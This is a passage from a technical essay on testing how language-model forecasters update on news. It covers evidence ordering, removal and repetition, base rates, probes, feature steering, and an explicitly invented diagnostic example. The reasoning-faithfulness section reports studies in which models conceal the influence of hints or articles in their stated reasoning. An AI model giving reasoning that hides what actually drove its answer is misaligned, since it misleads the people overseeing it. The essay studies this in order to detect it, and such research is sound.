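The next table shows the forecasts that several rules would produce for an event that starts at 50%. Good news warrants raising the forecast to 70%, and equally strong bad news would return it to 50%. The last column covers the case where such events happen only 20% of the time, so the same good news warrants a forecast of 37%. The table also includes two further faults because these experiments are good at exposing them.

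| Rule | Good news | Good, then bad | Bad, then good | Good news repeated | Good news, 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (also the average with noise) | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 37% |
| Slow updating | 60% | 55% | 45% | 65% | 28% |
| Diagnostic expectations | 78% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 47% |
| Entrenchment | 75% | 58% | 42% | 81% | 34% |
| Counting repeats as new | 70% | 50% | 50% | 84% | 37% |
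| Ignoring the base rate | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

The two rules for numerical series need their own version of the test. Suppose a series of pure noise around zero ends with the values 4 and 20. A forecaster that repeats the last value predicts 20, and one with a perceived persistence of 0.5 predicts 10. Swapping the last two values, or deleting the final one, changes these forecasts to 4 and 2, while the rational forecast stays at zero. Restating the latest value in a closing sentence should not change either forecast. Supplying the long-run average should help a forecaster that had misjudged it, but not one that repeats the last value.

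### Reordering the news

In the table, slow updating and entrenchment leave the final forecast closer to the first item, while diagnostic expectations leave it closer to the last. The researcher should reorder the articles but keep their dates, because an October poll should supersede a July poll wherever the two appear in the prompt.

The order of evidence affects language models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with neutral text in the other positions. It then compared the model's belief when the evidence came first with its average belief for the three later positions. Having Qwen3 reason in writing before answering lowered the difference (first minus later) by 0.49 decibels, which on the usual decibel scale for odds is less than 3 percentage points near 50%. *Elicitation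 Matters* (2026) gave observations to a language model and to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model. The order of the observations didn't affect the Gaussian process's final state, but it could change the language model's results.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) recommends averaging a model's answers over several orderings of the evidence. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence each, averaging improved the logarithmic score by 0.104 per token (a word or part of a word) for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer should still keep the answer from each ordering, because the average hides whether the model favoured early or late evidence.

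### Removing one item

Removing the good-news article should lower the forecast by 20 points. Removing it lowers the slow updater's forecast by 10 points, the entrenched forecaster's by 25 and the diagnostic forecaster's by 28. A researcher who knows how much the article should change the forecast can therefore use this experiment to tell slow updating from entrenchment without waiting for outcomes.

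*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines an item's influence by sampling a model's answer with everything in the prompt, then four more without the item, and checking whether the answer still matches the one the item supports. According to the paper, this measures dependence, not internal reliance, since an item that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. Asking for probabilities reduces the problem, because an article can move a forecast from 60% to 70% without changing the answer. But if two articles report the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so the researcher should also remove both together. Jhang points out that a forecast already at 100% can't rise, so strengthening evidence will seem to have no effect.

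Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran the removal experiment on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. It answers open-ended questions and gives the probability that its answer is right. The researchers removed one news article at a time from 354 questions, for a total of 1,303 removals, and averaged three answers to each version. The stated probability changed by more than 5 points in 460 of the removals (35%).

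Noise could account for many of those changes. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the difference between two three-answer averages has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Chance alone would then produce a change above the 5-point threshold in about 35% of removals. That much noise is plausible, since Turtel and colleagues' results imply 6 to 10 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging ten or twenty answers per version would make the effect of a single article much clearer.

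The researchers also inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into 489 questions. The forecaster accepted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of them. This doesn't establish overreaction, because a forecaster with no reason to distrust a plausible article should change its forecast. A more informative test would compare the forecaster's response to a careful report with its response to a weak one making the same claim.

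### Repeating an old item

Repeating old news separates rules that look alike on other tests. A slow updater moves further in the direction of the old news, because its first update was too small. A diagnostic forecaster moves back, from 78% to 70%, because there is no new information to exaggerate. A forecaster that mistakes the repeat for new evidence goes to 84%.

How far a forecast should move depends on how much new information the second report adds. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built artificial cases where this amount is known exactly. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the dependence between reports from the same source, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical reports).

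If the starting probability is 50% and three reports from one source agree, the forecast should be 87% when the reports' dependence is 0, 74% at 0.3, 69% at 0.6 and 65% at 1. Counting the source once gives 65%, which is right if the reports are copies but too low if each adds some information.

Shao and colleagues told four models to count each source once. When reports had separate errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Following the instruction introduces almost exactly that much error by itself, so both models' answers must have been nearly perfect before they received it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse in these cases, but the instruction helped it when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna improved even though it rarely followed the instruction exactly.

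An instruction to "count each source once" may therefore not fix double counting. The prompts also told the models how dependent the reports were, so the models didn't have to recognise, for example, that five news articles all came from one press release. A forecaster could fail at that and still do the arithmetic correctly.

### Supplying the base rate

Stating the base rate reveals a forecaster that uses only the news. In the table, such a forecaster gives 70% whether similar events usually happen half the time or a fifth of the time. Stating the base rate can also correct a bad starting forecast, as it did in OptimismBench, where every model's skew disappeared.

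A model may also use the base rate but give it too little weight. To measure this, a researcher can keep the news fixed, vary the base rate, and regress the log odds of the answers on the log odds of the base rate. The slope is 1 for a rational forecaster and lower for a model that underweights the base rate.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured a similar weight with arithmetic problems. They recorded the probability a model gave each possible answer, then showed it an answer from an outside source such as a calculator. A rational model would have given its earlier odds a weight of 1, but the measured weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. If a forecaster gave a 20% base rate those weights, its forecast after the good news would be between 49% and 64%, when the correct figure is 37%. This is only an illustration, because a model may treat a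 stated base rate differently from its own tentative answer to an arithmetic problem.

In these tests, the prompt should state the base rate rather than leave the model to work it out. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true or false). Asking for these before the starting and final probabilities, instead of after them, substantially changed the models' estimates. If a researcher asks for such intermediate steps in only one version of a prompt, the versions differ in that request as well as in whatever the researcher meant to test.

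### When added news makes forecasts worse

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026; first released in November 2025) examines what goes wrong when models receive news. Karkar and Chopra gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from prediction platforms, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before each question opened. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions from 40% to 68% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment questions from 68% to 40%. Each category had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven answers.

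The researchers identified three recurring faults in the models' reasoning. They call the first recency bias. One model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on 13 June, but changed its answer after reading headlines about record highs. The second is rumour overweighting. A model switched to predicting tariffs on China above 150% after reading that an increase was "likely". The third is definition drift. In a question about applications to MATS, one model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, but after reading text snippets it answered about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

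These suspicions are useful, but the examples don't show how common each fault is, and a single miss is weak evidence that a model gave recent headlines too much weight. The researcher could test them by moving the recent headlines to the start of the prompt, replacing "likely to rise" with "signed into law", or adding a sentence explaining what MATS stands for. Definition drift is the most important fault to separate from the others because it isn't a mistake in weighing evidence, but in a regression it would look like a large, mistaken revision and push b towards overreaction.

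The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If it had put the probability of "yes" above 50% whenever it answered "yes" and below 50% whenever it answered "no", its score could not have exceeded 0.34. Most likely, the scoring treated confidence in a "no" as the probability of a "yes".

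### What written reasoning can show

Reading a forecaster's reasoning is the quickest way to identify a possible faulty rule, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models can justify answers without disclosing the bias behind them, even when the prompt contains no trick. Models that reason at length before answering also did this, though less often.

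Sarfati and colleagues removed an article and compared the change in the forecast with the change in the reasoning. The two were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.22). The forecast moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. Some of the 107 may be noise rather than hidden influence. When a forecast changes by chance, the reasoning should change by no more than that normal amount about half of the time, so random changes could explain all 107 cases if they made up a little under half of the 460.

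Another experiment's results are harder to explain by noise. A larger model from the same family had to answer immediately, with its reasoning section left empty. On 67% of the main test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Its average confidence on each question with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For this model, the forecast was mostly settled before it wrote any explanation. An instruction to "reason more carefully about base rates" might therefore change the explanation more than the forecast.

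Results also depend on whether the researcher reads the model's private reasoning or only its final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) put hints in prompts and checked whether models acknowledged them. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its private reasoning but in none of its final answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword matching, and the study's two methods of judging faithfulness gave overall rates of 70% and 83%. Even so, a gap of 93 points is a strong reason to keep the full reasoning and not just the summary that users see.

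*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, a forecaster influenced by an article about a poll might write about the challenger's momentum and never name the article. This is a fair criticism of keyword checks, but a weaker one of Sarfati and colleagues' removal test, which checked for any change in the text beyond the usual variation.

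Another weakness of asking the model to check its own work is that it may recognise an error and still make it. On one kind of logic problem in Kawada and Kellis's experiments, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. A forecaster might likewise agree that an article reports only a rumour and then forecast as if the rumour were confirmed.

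### Scanning and steering internal features

With an open model, researchers can also examine the internal activity that precedes an answer. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on this activity to predict whether a forecast would turn out correct. When they removed or inserted articles, the probe's output tracked the change in the stated probability better than the reasoning did (a rank correlation of 0.57), and it moved in the same direction as the probability 84% of the time. The probe is therefore useful for detecting changes that the explanation omits, but it doesn't identify the rule that caused them.

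Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, tried to identify the concepts themselves. They used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that separates the internal activity of the model, Gemma-2-9B, into 131,072 features, most of them inactive at any moment. They selected 7,278 of these features and grouped them under 46 economic topics, such as inflation and risk aversion. They could then measure how much each topic contributed to a forecast, or strengthen a feature and see how the answer changed.

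They repeated much of Bybee's survey of newspaper articles with this model. Its answers resembled professional forecasts for most variables, but for the 2008 crisis it predicted that the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills would rise. It explained that frightened investors would buy the bills, but such buying would push the rate down. When they strengthened a feature associated with quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank), the model predicted a fall and cited the central bank's response.

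That repair doesn't prove that the model erred because it neglected the central bank. Strengthening the feature might push any forecast of this rate down, including in years when the rate rose. A stricter test would check that the same adjustment leaves correct forecasts unchanged, and that weakening the feature produces the same error in cases the model had gotten right.

The optimism experiment comes closer to this standard because it worked in both directions. The model classified about 2.1 million news alerts on US companies as good or bad for the share price. Strengthening a feature for positive sentiment steadily raised the proportion it called good, and weakening the feature lowered it. A trading strategy based on the model's answers also did better with the feature weakened, as its Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Each ratio has a standard error of about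 0.3 over ten years, but the difference between them is estimated more precisely because the two strategies are similar and are compared on the same days.

Telling the model in the prompt to be "less optimistic" caused abrupt changes and made the strategy worse than leaving the model alone. This may be because such instructions affect more than their target. In a related experiment, an instruction to be more risk-averse also changed the activity of unrelated topics, in one case by about half as much as it changed risk aversion. At high strength, the instruction made the model prefer a project worth $7 million to an equally risky one worth $12 million. An instruction such as "don't overreact" is therefore a poor test of a suspected fault, because an improvement could come from changing something else.

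Chen and colleagues also asked the model which topics had mattered to each forecast. For four of the 14 variables, including the Treasury bill rate, its answers had no statistically significant relation to the measured contributions. This disagreement alone doesn't prove the model's answers wrong, because the measurements are also approximations. But researchers can use steering to test the measured contributions, and they can't test a self-report that way.

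### Bayes' rule against updating in words

A forecaster that calculates its updates openly would be much easier to diagnose. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a search agent that keeps a running probability and a written summary of the evidence on each side, and revises both after every search. He then replayed the same evidence through explicit Bayesian updating:

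log odds after = log odds before + α × sum of ln[(y + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)]

For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen (y) and if it were not (n). The factor α reduces the weight of all the results to allow for overlap between them.

Suppose three articles each score 8 for "yes" and 3 for "no". One article at full weight raises a 50% forecast to 71%, and all three raise it to 93%. If they repeat the same story, 93% is far too high. With an α of 0.35, the three raise it only to 72%.

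On 80 ForecastBench questions, the best explicit version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for updating in words and 63.1 for using no evidence. The explicit method did clearly worse than updating in words even though Murphy chose the best α for each version on the same 80 questions, which favoured the explicit method. For one version the best α was zero, which means that using its ratings made the forecasts worse.

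The fault probably lies in the ratings, not in Bayes' rule, whose results are only as good as the likelihoods put into it. How typical a text seems only roughly indicates its probability. The explicit version is still better for diagnosis because it records a separate weight for every search result, so a researcher can check whether the forecaster misjudged one article or added several up wrongly. A developer could run it alongside the more accurate system for this purpose.

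The running probabilities from the verbal method are also informative but easy to misread. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one of five runs, the forecast fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, then rose to 65% when the agent found the president's order renaming the gulf. It stayed there for seven more steps, then dropped to 28% at submission. Murphy attributes the final drop to the model combining two earlier doubts about the site's old-fashioned maps, not to a new search result. Someone who matched each revision to the latest search would have wrongly diagnosed an overreaction to new evidence.

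### A worked diagnosis

Heron, the forecaster in this example, and all its results are invented. Heron is a language model with a search tool. It gives a probability for each of 800 yes-or-no questions once a week for three weeks. Its developer randomly sets aside 400 of the questions before looking at any results.

On the other 400, b for the latest revision is −0.40, with a standard error of 0.15. The revisions have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their variance is 225 and their covariance with the errors is −90. The developer reruns the whole system ten times per question, including the search, and finds noise with a standard deviation of 6 points, or a variance of 36. On its own, this noise would produce a b of only −0.16. Removing the noise from both the covariance and the variance gives a coefficient of (−90 + 36)/(225 − 72), or −0.35, so most of the pattern remains. Replaying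 the forecasts with every earlier article still in the prompt hardly changes the pattern, which rules out lost articles as the main cause.

The Martingale Score, also corrected for noise, is −0.08, which means that high forecasts tend to come down. This counts against entrenchment. Of the rules in the first table, diagnostic expectations now look like the best explanation for a forecaster of news events. But Heron's reasoning suggests a rule that isn't in that table. Heron often writes that "several outlets confirm" a story, when the saved articles show that many of those outlets were copying one news agency.

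The developer checks the recorded forecasts and finds that Heron's largest errors follow the most widely copied stories. Those stories were also the most important ones, so either rule could explain the pattern. The developer then runs an experiment on 100 new questions where Heron's forecast is between 30% and 70%. With one relevant article in the prompt, the forecast moves by 12 points on average. Four unrelated articles of the same length make no difference. Four rewrites of the relevant article raise the move to 21 points. Swapping the order of good and bad news changes the result by less than a point, whereas under diagnostic expectations, the forecast would lean clearly towards the last item.

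To confirm the diagnosis, the developer uses artificial cases with a known answer, like those of Shao and colleagues. Heron starts at 50% and reads three agreeing reports, each with a 65% chance of being right.

| Reports | Correct probability | Heron's average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three with separate errors | 87% | 85% |
| One report and two copies | 65% | 84% |

Heron combines independent reports well but treats copies as independent too. A general instruction to react less would make its good answers worse, and an instruction to count each source once might do the same. The developer instead changes the search step to merge articles that come from the same original report.

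The developer runs a last check on the 400 questions set aside at the start. Replaying the saved articles for those questions through the old version gives a b of −0.36. With copies merged, b is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.20. The main fault appears to be gone, but 400 questions are too few to rule out that the forecaster still moves a fifth too far after news, which would give a b of −0.17.
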